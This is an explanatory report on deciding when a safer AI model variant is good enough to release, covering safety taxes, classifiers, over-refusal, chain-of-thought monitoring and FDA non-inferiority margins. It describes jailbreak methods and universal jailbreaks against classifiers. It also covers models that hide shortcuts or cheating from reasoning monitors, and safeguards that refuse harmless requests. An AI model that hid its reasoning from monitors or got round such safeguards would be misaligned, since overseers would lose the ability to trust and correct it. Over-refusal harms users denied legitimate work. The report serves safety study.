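# Deciding when a safer AI model is good enough to deploy

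## The choice between a safer model and a more capable one

An AI developer often has two versions of a new model, one more useful and the other safer. The safer version refuses some requests, lacks some knowledge or works behind a filter, so it does less, costs more to run or earns less money. Before the release, someone has to decide whether the safer version is good enough. The problem is especially serious for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the same skill that helps a security engineer find a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief find it.

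Anthropic handled this choice for one model on June 9, 2026, by releasing it in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company has kept this arrangement since. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair as one model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organizations that apply for it.

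A safer variant is any version of a model, or of the system around it, that a developer has changed to lower the risk of harm. The baseline model is the less restricted version it is compared with, which can still have safeguards. In the June release, Fable 5 was the safer variant and Mythos 5, which kept some safeguards of its own, was the baseline.

### How developers make a model safer

The most common method is safety training. After pretraining, in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text, the model will produce harmful text about as readily as harmless text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, including refusals, and on comparisons in which people or another AI system pick the better of two answers. The trained model declines, for example, to give instructions for building a bomb, but the knowledge stays in the model. The Frontier Model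 Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, warns that users can get around the refusals (a "jailbreak") by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and that a short round of retraining on harmful examples can undo the refusals. Developers who push the training harder run into over-refusal, where the model also turns down harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

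A developer can also remove dangerous material, such as documents on weapons development, from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. But much of this material also has beneficial uses. Research on pathogens can help with both vaccines and weapons, and a filter that removed all of it would make the model much less useful for medicine. Even after filtering, a model may piece the missing knowledge together from harmless texts, or a user may supply it in the request.

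Training data can shape a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Models trained on less text about AI chose the harmful option less often in test scenarios. Models trained on extra, invented documents about AI systems behaving well chose it far less often still. At least at this small scale, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

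A classifier is a smaller AI system that makes no change to the main model but screens its requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The system may then refuse the request or send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Fable 5, answers most biology questions sent to Fable 5, and the user gets a notice of the switch.

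A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier blocks. With any given classifier, a developer can catch more dangerous requests only by accepting more false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, uses the term more narrowly, for blocked uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic separately acknowledges that the classifier deliberately blocks some benign work within a safety margin around dangerous topics. The wider definition is better for working out what users lose, because a student whose harmless question falls inside that margin is blocked whether or not the developer intended it.

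Mythos 5 relies on limiting access. The developer checks who the users are and what they want the model for, and gives the less restricted version only to those who pass, such as a team that defends a power grid or a laboratory working on vaccines. Approved users lose little or no performance, but they have to prove their identity and sometimes accept monitoring. A criminal who takes over one of their accounts also gets the less restricted model.

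The last method concerns models that might misbehave even without a malicious user. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another AI system, can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that a smaller model made to reason at length could come close to the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. A developer could therefore release the smaller model and pay for the extra computation. OpenAI calls this cost a monitorability tax and thinks it may become necessary as models take on work with higher stakes. The finding is tentative because the researchers trained each size of model only once.

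Developers usually combine several of these methods. Their choice matters to the release decision because the methods differ in whom they affect and how easily they can be undone. Safety training and data removal change the model for everyone. A classifier mainly affects users whose requests it blocks, although screening also adds some delay and computation to other requests. A developer can loosen a classifier the week after release, but has to train the model again to restore removed data.

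### The safety tax and its baseline

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is what the safer variant loses against the baseline in performance, speed, running cost or revenue. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for safety researchers, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to release the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between a dangerous system and no system. Real cases should fall in between.

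*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the labour and money spent making the model safe, and the delay before release. Once a developer has two finished versions, the labour and money are already spent and should not affect the choice between them, but the developer can still trade performance against delay. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. It wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and promised to narrow them later. Waiting would have given it time to reduce the safeguards' false positives before release, but everyone would have gone without the model in the meantime.

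The apparent size of the tax depends on which baseline is used. Leike measured from an unaligned model, one that has only been pretrained. Against that baseline the tax can be negative, since a raw model is hard to use, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred a version trained to follow instructions. For a biologist, Fable 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 without its biology safeguards, but it is no worse than Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked questions, and it is better for everything else. A customer comparing vendors will use the best model a rival sells as the baseline. These comparisons are all reasonable, but only a comparison with the version the developer could have released instead isolates the effect of the safeguards.

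### Good enough, needed, or worth the price

People who argue about a release often run three questions together.

A safer variant is adequate if it still does the job well enough, which can be judged only once someone has specified the job and how much loss of capability is tolerable. The same variant can be adequate for most of the public but not for a particular profession. A lawyer who drafts contracts with Fable 5 may never notice the safeguards, while a vaccine researcher whose questions keep going to a weaker model will notice them every day.

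A necessity test rules out the more dangerous option when a less dangerous one would serve the purpose. With only two options, this is nearly the reverse of an adequacy test, but a necessity test covers every alternative, including an older model, ordinary laboratory software, or the unrestricted model in the hands of a few vetted people. The safer variant is not adequate for the vaccine researcher's work, but that does not mean the public needs the baseline, because giving this one researcher vetted access to it would serve the purpose with less danger.

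Another test is whether the gain in safety justifies the loss of capability. This depends on how large the gain is, and the result can contradict both of the other tests. If the safer variant is adequate, but the baseline would give an attacker nothing that a search engine or a rival's model does not already offer, then the marginal risk (the risk the release adds to what is already possible) is close to zero. Even a small loss of capability would then add almost no safety. If the variant is plainly inadequate for biologists, but the baseline would put a biological weapon within reach of an amateur, many people would accept slower biological research to avoid that risk.

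Arguments go wrong when people treat evidence on one of these questions as an answer to another. A developer who shows that the safer variant scores almost as well as the baseline has addressed whether the variant is adequate, but not whether its safeguards stop any attacks. A critic who collects examples of harmless work that a classifier blocked has shown that the safeguards have a drawback, and would still have to show that the drawback is too great.

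Other fields have had to develop similar tests for their own products. The deciding factor is often adequacy in drug trials, necessity in some areas of law, and cost in engineering rules.

### Who has to prove it, and who decides

The evidence on a new model is seldom conclusive. The Frontier Model Forum, which has no motive to disparage its members, says the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well alignment works. Developers still have to decide whether to deploy, so they need a rule for when the evidence is inconclusive.

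The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and to lose if the evidence does not settle the matter. Suppose testers spend a month trying to get past a classifier and fail. The classifier may be robust, or the testers may not have been good enough. On this evidence, the developer may have to keep the model back if it has to prove that the model is safe, but the release goes ahead if its opponents have to prove that the model is dangerous. The standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be, also matters, since a month of failed attacks might meet a low standard and fall well short of a high one. Users can bear a burden too. An organization that applies for Mythos has to make a case for itself, while a member of the public who opens Fable does not.

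The developer usually decides first whether a model is safe enough to release. In the procedure the Forum describes, a company tests whether its model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, applies safeguards if it has, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments can set conditions before a release or restrict a model afterwards, and a court may have to judge the design much later if someone who was harmed sues. Who decides matters partly because people with a stake in the release want different things.

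### Who bears which cost

For the developer, the tax means lost sales. Leike argued that if several companies start with equally capable models and one accepts a performance tax on some ability, customers who care about that ability will move to a competitor. Switching models is easy, which makes them more likely to leave. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he cautioned that the products also differed in other ways. Even a company without rivals would lose some income, because a weaker product is worth less to its customers and earns nothing while its release is delayed.

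The Fable models offer little evidence of how safeguards affect a developer's business. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on these models for thirty days to detect attacks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) listed this data retention among several reasons for a quarter of slower growth. The other reasons, including a strong competing model, could explain the slowdown on their own. The safer variant also brings in income. Anthropic had held back its earlier Mythos model from general release until it had safeguards it trusted, so without the safer variant it might have had no model of this class to sell to the public.

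The loss of usefulness affects some users much more than others. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate scientific or security work could end up with the weaker model. Nearly all of the loss falls on biologists, chemists and security specialists, who are also among the people best placed to find a treatment or fix a vulnerability.

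Much of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on people who neither make the model nor use it, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker has shut down. They have no contract with the developer and cannot take their business elsewhere. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus treats harms such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to the company and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. The omission is not surprising, since a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it shows how these risks look from inside a company. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation make the developer bear some of the harm to outsiders. The rest does not affect its decisions unless it chooses to consider it or someone makes it do so.

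Caution can also harm outsiders. A patient may wait longer for a drug when a classifier slows the laboratory down, and when a defender misses a flaw in shared software, everyone who relies on that software stays exposed. Most of these people will never know that a release decision affected them, for better or worse, and they are unlikely to be present when it is made.

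## Measuring what a safer version loses and gains

The simplest measure of the safety tax is a subtraction. A developer gives the baseline and the safer variant the same fixed set of tests and compares the scores:

$$\text{safety tax} = \text{baseline's score} - \text{safer variant's score}$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the baseline's accuracy minus the safer variant's. If the baseline gets 80% of the questions right and the safer variant gets 76%, the tax is 4 percentage points. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the same definition, except that it sets the tax to zero when a model reasons better after safety training, where subtraction would give a negative number.

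The formula is easy to apply, but it measures only performance on the chosen tests. A safer variant that matches the baseline on every test may still be slower, cost more to run, refuse harmless requests and lose customers. An average score can also hide much worse performance for a few users.

### What safety training does to test scores

Some of the largest measured losses in capability from safety training occur in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. They did this with two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed line of thought leads straight to a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length first. They then measured each version's accuracy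 on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (the baseline) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Baseline trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Baseline trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

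DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. The model from before the reasoning training is a serious alternative to both, because it reasons better than the DirectRefusal version and gives fewer harmful answers than the SafeChain version.

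Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this kind of training, but their results on two other reasoning models show that the amount of capability lost for a given gain in safety varies a lot. SafeChain training lowered a DeepSeek model's harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by only 1 point. A model called LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA after the same training and did not become safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

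These numbers probably overstate what a commercial model loses. The safety training used only harmful questions, with no ordinary tasks mixed in to preserve other skills, and the DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight processors. All three reasoning models came from the same original model, so the experiment is weak evidence about other model families.

More careful training can avoid part of the loss. Safety training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves safety fastest, but some of that change may also disturb parameters the model needs for other work.

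Sun and colleagues tried to remove the harmful part of each step. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, works out which directions matter for ordinary skills by computing gradients on a few hundred ordinary examples. If $g$ is the safety gradient and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the ordinary gradients, the method replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

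The subtracted term is the part of the safety step that lies along the ordinary directions. The rest is at right angles to them, so a small enough step leaves performance on the ordinary examples unchanged. Real steps have a finite size and the directions shift as the model changes, so the method recomputes the directions at intervals.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 10,000 safety examples and two stages of training. Ordinary safety training lowered the model's score from 64.3 to 51.9 on a test of following precise instructions. With projection the score was 64.0, a loss of 0.3 points instead of 12.4, and the model refused harmful requests slightly more reliably. On a general knowledge exam, however, projection made the loss larger. The score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 with ordinary safety training and to 70.6 with projection.

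In a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, projection reduced the loss in instruction following from 24 points to nearly 10, but it also removed some of the safety gain. The method lengthened one stage of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The study's headline figure, an "average gain" that rises from 34% to 43% on Qwen, combines safety and capability scores, so it does not show how much capability the model lost.

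Projection protects only the skills its designers thought to include. When the researchers used only examples of helpfulness, most of the loss in factual accuracy remained, but it nearly disappeared when they used examples of truthfulness. Other methods don't fully eliminate the loss either. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods it reviewed reduced the safety tax but left a slight loss.

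Changing the data used before safety training can also make a model less capable. Tice and colleagues added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text. These documents cut the rate at which the model chose the harmful option from 45% to 9%. After the usual later training, the models with these documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability tests, depending on when the documents were added.

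Tice and colleagues call this average loss minimal, but it varied widely between tests. In the version trained with the documents throughout, scores fell by 11 points on a test of school science and by 11 on a test of physical common sense, while the score for following instructions did not change. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the team trained each variant only once and could not say how much of the difference was due to chance. Judging whether a loss of 4 points is acceptable also requires a limit, which someone should set before seeing the results, as drug researchers do.

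### What an average score hides

Standard tests are poor at detecting over-refusal because ordinary exam questions rarely trigger a model's safeguards, and averaging dilutes the effect of those that do. Suppose 2% of the questions in a test suite concern biology and the safer variant refuses all of them. Its average score then falls by at most 2 points, the same drop as if it had become slightly worse at everything. Most users would hardly notice either change, but refusing all biology questions makes the model useless to a biologist.

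Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, from early 2025, show how developers measure false positives and running costs. A "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training examples from this list, then used them to train two classifiers. One screens requests, and the other reads each answer as it is being written and can stop it partway, so users do not have to wait for the check.

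With these classifiers, the system refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. The extra refusals are a small share of all traffic, but their effect depends on whose requests the classifiers block. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were about chemistry and all 38 extra refusals fell on those, the classifiers would block 38% of chemistry requests.

The figures for what the safer model loses also come from a different version than the best-known evidence of its safety, so a developer who quotes them together describes neither version. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. But that prototype refused far more requests than the later version with the 0.38% figure, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks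 instead. The later version refused over 95% of those attacks, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

The successor system lowered the refusal rate on real traffic to 0.05%, or 5 requests in 10,000. It screens every exchange with classifiers that need little compute and passes only the suspicious ones to more compute-intensive classifiers, which read the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a fortyfold reduction in compute, but this is relative to the team's own new classifier before these improvements, so it does not mean that the original 23.7% fell by a factor of forty.

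The two papers also disagree about the old system. The 2025 paper presented its drawbacks as compatible with practical deployment, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that the same drawbacks "limited the deployment viability". The measurements had not changed, but a newer system now avoided most of those drawbacks, which may have made them seem less acceptable.

The loss can also depend on the language in which someone writes. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program. They took four open models and compared each with a copy that lacked its tendency to refuse. Both versions answered 300 questions in each of six languages, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The cost of safety training in a language is the rate at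 which the copy without safeguards won. The extra cost relative to English is then

$$\text{extra cost}_L = \text{cost}_L - \text{cost}_{\text{English}}$$

Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the extra loss compared with English was 19.3 points for Gemma 3, 10.9 for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 for Llama 3.3. For Qwen3 it was minus 10.3, so English speakers lost more. The researchers conclude that speakers of other languages "consistently" lose more, which is too strong because the result clearly holds in only two of the four models. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safeguards that often fail to engage outside English. Their data support this only modestly, since safety training reduced Qwen3's unsafe answers by 72 points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages.

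The gaps for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are more convincing. They shrank when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, but were still 13.3 and 8.0 points. On questions that do not look dangerous, Gemma's gap fell to 6.2 points and Qwen's vanished, which suggests that the safeguards cause most of the gap. Outright refusals explain only part of the loss. The safety-trained model often answered but left out useful detail, which a count of refusals would miss.

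The study's evidence about how much users lose is weaker than its evidence about which users lose more. The judge usually preferred the safety-trained Gemma to a copy with its safeguards removed, which won only about 18% of the time in English and 34% to 39% in the other languages. One reason may be that removing the safeguards also damaged the copy, which scored somewhat lower on ordinary tests.

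Lost sales are harder to study in a laboratory. If a model's score drops by 2 points, the developer may lose no customers because none of them notice, or a whole group of customers because the drop falls entirely on their work. Only sales data can show which happened, and by then prices and rival products will usually have changed too, so the effect of the drop is hard to isolate.

### Paying in computation

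A developer can sometimes make a model safer without lowering its test score by using more computing power. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is the extra computing power needed to get the same score from a smaller model that is easier to check.

To put a number on how easy a model is to check, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiply two rates:

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

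A monitor's true positive rate is the share of misbehavior, or whatever else it is meant to detect, that it catches. Its true negative rate is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Its score is the product of the two rates. A monitor with 90% on both scores 0.81, one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, let each reason at different lengths, and compared models that did equally well on mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model has to reason at greater length to match a larger one, which can do more of its thinking in internal calculations that a monitor cannot read. The monitor therefore has more of the smaller model's reasoning to read.

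The smaller model does less computing per word, but it writes so many more words that the total goes up. For example, if it needed a quarter of the computing per word and wrote eight times as many words, each answer would take twice as much computing. Since the two models score about the same, the safety tax formula would show little or no loss.

OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" to mean the small loss of capability that appears when the comparison holds computing constant. A developer willing to pay for the extra computing could use it to let the large model think longer, and would get a somewhat more capable system that is harder to monitor. The comparison leaves out waiting time, although longer reasoning can also slow the answer.

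Higher running costs matter less if a developer can confine them to a few dangerous actions. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay, gives a simple calculation. The essay supposes that 0.1% of an AI agent's actions carry catastrophic risk, and that making these safe takes a hundred times the usual computing. Out of 1,000 actions, 999 cost one unit each and the last costs 100, for a total of 1,099 instead of 1,000. The system as a whole costs about 10% more. In general, if a fraction $f$ of actions costs $m$ times as much as usual,

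$$\text{overall increase} = f(m-1)$$

The result is very sensitive to $f$. If 1% of actions need the expensive treatment instead of 0.1%, the total cost roughly doubles. The developer also has to find the dangerous actions, and any screening of the other 99.9% adds to the cost. Dangerous actions that the developer misses get no extra protection.

The essay suggests designing work so that only a few steps carry risk, much as a company gives only a few trusted employees access to its bank account. It also notes that risk might be too widely spread for this to work. That seems more likely for a chatbot, whose users can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, than for an agent that updates important databases, where the critical steps are easy to identify. A 10% average also understates the effect on a customer whose work consists mostly of the expensive actions.

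### Checking that the gain is real

These losses are justified only if the safer variant really is safer, and safety scores can mislead as easily as capability scores. After one stage of ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 90 out of 100 on Sun and colleagues' test of refusing harmful requests, twice its original score. But an automated attack that searches for wording to break the safeguards still succeeded 32% of the time, down from 82% before the training. A developer who saw only the first result would have thought the model much safer than it was.

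Training can also teach a model to hide its intent while it keeps misbehaving. OpenAI has warned that this can happen when a model's reasoning is under strong, direct supervision. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts during a test and discusses 80 of them in its reasoning. After training that penalizes such talk, it takes 90 and discusses only 30. A monitor reading the reasoning would report that shortcuts had fallen by more than 60%, when the total had fallen by only 10%.

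Guan and colleagues tested whether their evaluations would detect such concealment. They rewarded one model for making its reasoning generally uninformative, and its monitorability dropped sharply. They trained another to avoid mentioning three topics, including cheating on its training tasks. Its monitorability fell slightly on only one of their 13 evaluations, so a developer running fewer evaluations could easily have missed the decline.

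A safety score can also rise because the training resembles the test. Suppose a developer trains a model on invented dilemmas much like the ones in its safety test. The score would rise whether the model became safer in general or only learned the right answer to that kind of dilemma and behaved as before elsewhere.

Tice and colleagues guarded against this by withholding a set of questions when they wrote their invented documents. The precaution was worthwhile because adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised harmful choices from 45% to 51% on questions with matching documents but left them at 40% on the withheld ones. Documents about good behavior had a broader effect, cutting harmful choices on the withheld questions from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorized the right answers. But the withheld questions had the same format as the others, a short scenario with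 two options, so they are weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task with real tools.

A variant can therefore look safer without being safer. Before accepting a loss of capability, a developer should test the version it intends to release on attacks and situations not used in training, and check what the model does as well as what it writes. The worst case is a variant that misbehaves as often as the baseline but no longer reveals it in its reasoning, because users then get a model that is both less capable and more dangerous than the one it replaced.

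## How medicine decides that a safer treatment is good enough

A new drug may have fewer side effects than the established one but not work quite as well. Researchers test such drugs in a non-inferiority trial, which checks whether the loss of effectiveness is smaller than a limit set in advance, called the non-inferiority margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, is a standard account of the method.

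### Setting the margin

Most drug trials compare a new drug with a placebo. When an established drug prevents death or permanent injury, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so every patient gets either the established drug or the new one. The trial then can't show directly that the new drug works at all, so researchers have to infer it from how well the established drug did in older trials.

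The starting point is the established drug's whole advantage over a placebo, which the FDA calls M1. Older trials provide an estimate of this advantage with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. To be cautious, the FDA usually sets M1 at the low end of that range. A new drug is still better than a placebo if its effect falls short of the established drug's by less than M1.

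Few patients would want a drug that is barely better than nothing, so the researchers then choose M2, the largest loss of effectiveness that doctors would accept. M2 cannot be larger than M1. For heart drugs it is usually half of M1, and for antibiotics, which have large effects, it is commonly 10 to 15 percentage points. The FDA allows a larger M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects, which lets researchers trade some effectiveness for safety.

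Finally, the researchers run the trial and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss. The new drug passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. A small trial has a wide interval, so the new drug will often fail even if it is just as good as the existing one. This suits a system where the maker has to prove that its drug works.

The FDA's example is reteplase, which dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Older trials had shown that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1. A new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points, which meant accepting the possibility of about one extra death per hundred patients. The trial of reteplase ruled out a larger increase than that, and the FDA approved the drug.

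### A worked example with two models

Suppose a developer sets a margin of 5 points and tests the baseline and the safer variant on separate random samples of $n$ tasks each. The baseline passes 80% of its tasks and the variant 78%. If $p_B$ and $p_S$ are these two pass rates, the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss is

$$(p_B - p_S) + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n} + \frac{p_S(1-p_S)}{n}}$$

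With 1,000 tasks each, the square root is about 1.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.6, and adding the observed loss of 2 gives an upper limit of 5.6, so the variant fails. With 2,000 tasks each, the upper limit is 4.5, and the variant passes.

| Tasks | 95% interval for the loss, in points | Result with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for each model | −1.6 to 5.6 | Fails |
| 2,000 for each model | −0.5 to 4.5 | Passes |
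| 4,000 for each model | 0.2 to 3.8 | Passes |

The 1,000-task test leaves open whether the variant loses too much. It also doesn't show that the two models are equally good, although the interval contains zero and many people would report "no significant difference" and infer that they are. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, calls that inference invalid. The mistake is easy to make with AI leaderboards. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. The models in those pairs may still differ by more than a user would tolerate.

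With 4,000 tasks each, the variant is clearly worse than the baseline and still passes, because the whole interval lies between zero and the margin. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming stresses this point in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (2008). A drug that passes is "not unacceptably worse" than the old one, which is a weaker claim than saying it is at least as good.

A developer can save many tasks by giving both models the same ones. Suppose they both attempt the same 1,000 tasks, the baseline alone solves $b = 60$ of them and the variant alone solves $c = 40$. The pass rates can still be 80% and 78%, but the upper limit is now

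$$\frac{b-c}{n} + \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or about 4.0 points, so the variant passes with 1,000 tasks. Patients in most drug trials can take only one of the two treatments, so this is a real advantage for AI testing.

Tests of AI agents are often far too small because each task is long and expensive. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared agents with and without a system that enforces rules on their actions, using 15 tasks and a margin of 10 points. The average difference was almost zero, but four of the six versions tested failed because their intervals were wider than the margin. Repeating the 15 tasks did not help much because runs of the same task are not independent evidence. *Stateful CARS* estimates that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

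### Who sets the margin

The calculation is routine once someone has chosen the margin, but choosing it means judging how much loss people should accept. When the FDA published draft guidance in 2010, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected that M2 was subjective and often poorly understood, and wanted new drugs to have to meet only M1. The final version kept M2 and, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, gave no new definition of it. M2 is subjective, but using M1 alone would also be a judgment, because it would mean deciding that patients should accept losing nearly all of the old drug's benefit.

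A company has reason to prefer a wide margin, because it makes the product more likely to pass and the trial cheaper. Fleming calculated the possible effect in antibiotic trials. If the established drug cures 80% of patients, a trial with a 15-point margin and 300 patients has a good chance of passing an equally good drug. It also has an 18% chance of passing a drug that cures only 70%, which means 50% more failures. Narrowing the margin to 10 points cuts this risk to 2.5% but requires 672 patients.

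Fixing the margin early prevents a company from choosing one that fits its results. But outsiders often can't check when the margin was fixed. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) found the margin in only 9% of registry entries filed for new trials in 2022 and 2023. For many of the other trials, researchers may have fixed it in an unpublished protocol. Of 208 published trials from an earlier period, 94% stated the margin but only 41% justified it. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found justifications in 54% of 114 trials. These cited the judgment of clinicians more often than that of patients, who bear any loss of effectiveness.

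AI researchers have started to use margins, with varying rigor. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models, which need less memory, on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. It sensibly justifies this margin by noting that moving up to a larger model gained at least 5.2 points, more than the 3-point loss allowed. Its conclusions hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, a narrow range. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, the researchers added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing the main results, and all five comparisons fell within it. They properly called this exploratory, and the FDA would not accept a margin chosen that way as proof.

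The harder problem for AI is finding an equivalent of M1. The nearest thing to a placebo is whatever people would use without the new model, which is often an older model. Suppose the older model in the worked example passes 76% of the tasks. The baseline's whole advantage is then 4 points, so a margin of 5 points would allow a safer variant that passes fewer tasks than the older model. A developer should therefore measure the older model before choosing a margin. This is much easier than in medicine, because testing an older model harms nobody.

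### Tests that hide a difference

Two treatments can look alike because both work or because neither does. Fleming's example is vancomycin, an antibiotic that cures many infections but not those caused by resistant bacteria. If a trial enrolled mostly patients with resistant infections, a useless new drug would do about as well as vancomycin and could pass the trial. The FDA therefore requires evidence that a trial could have detected a real difference, a property called assay sensitivity. It warns that non-inferiority trials are often uninformative for conditions such as depression and pain, because even effective drugs regularly fail to beat a placebo in trials for those conditions.

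Careless work in a trial also makes treatments look alike. This tends to hide a new drug's advantage in an ordinary trial, so the company has good reason to be careful, but it can help the company in a non-inferiority trial. If 10% of patients end up taking the other group's drug, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

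AI benchmarks have both problems. If the tasks are so easy that both models pass 99% of them, or so hard that both fail nearly all, scores won't drop by 5 points unless safety training does disastrous damage. Faulty test software has a similar effect to careless trials. If it crashes on a tenth of the tasks and counts them as failures for both models, a real loss of 5.5 points will appear as just under 5 and may fall within the margin.

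Including the older model in the test gives some protection, because a benchmark that can't separate the baseline from a model known to be weaker can't show that the safer variant is good enough either. But this only checks whether the test detects differences in general ability. A developer would also need to test tasks close to the subjects that a classifier blocks, and apply the margin to those tasks separately as well as to the overall average.

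The FDA also has to assume that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Streptokinase shows how this assumption can fail. Deaths from heart attacks were falling as general care improved, so even if the drug prevented the same proportion of deaths, it saved fewer lives per hundred patients, and a fixed margin of about 1 percentage point became too generous. The FDA switched to a relative margin for later clot-dissolving drugs. AI benchmarks go out of date much faster, so a margin justified by last year's models may be far too wide or too narrow for this year's.

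### Small losses that add up

Each new drug may become the standard for testing the next. If each drug that passes is slightly worse than the one before, the treatment can deteriorate over several generations even though every trial succeeded. Researchers call this bio-creep. For example, if each replacement lowers the true cure rate by 2 percentage points, a rate of 80% falls to 72% after four replacements.

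Fleming described how this nearly happened with drugs for suspected fungal infections in patients with weak immune systems. The evidence for the original drug was weak and came from trials with fewer than 100 patients. A second drug matched it. A third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second. In 2001 FDA advisers found the evidence for this use inadequate, but voriconazole would have passed under a margin of 15 or 20 percentage points and could have become the standard against which a fourth drug was compared.

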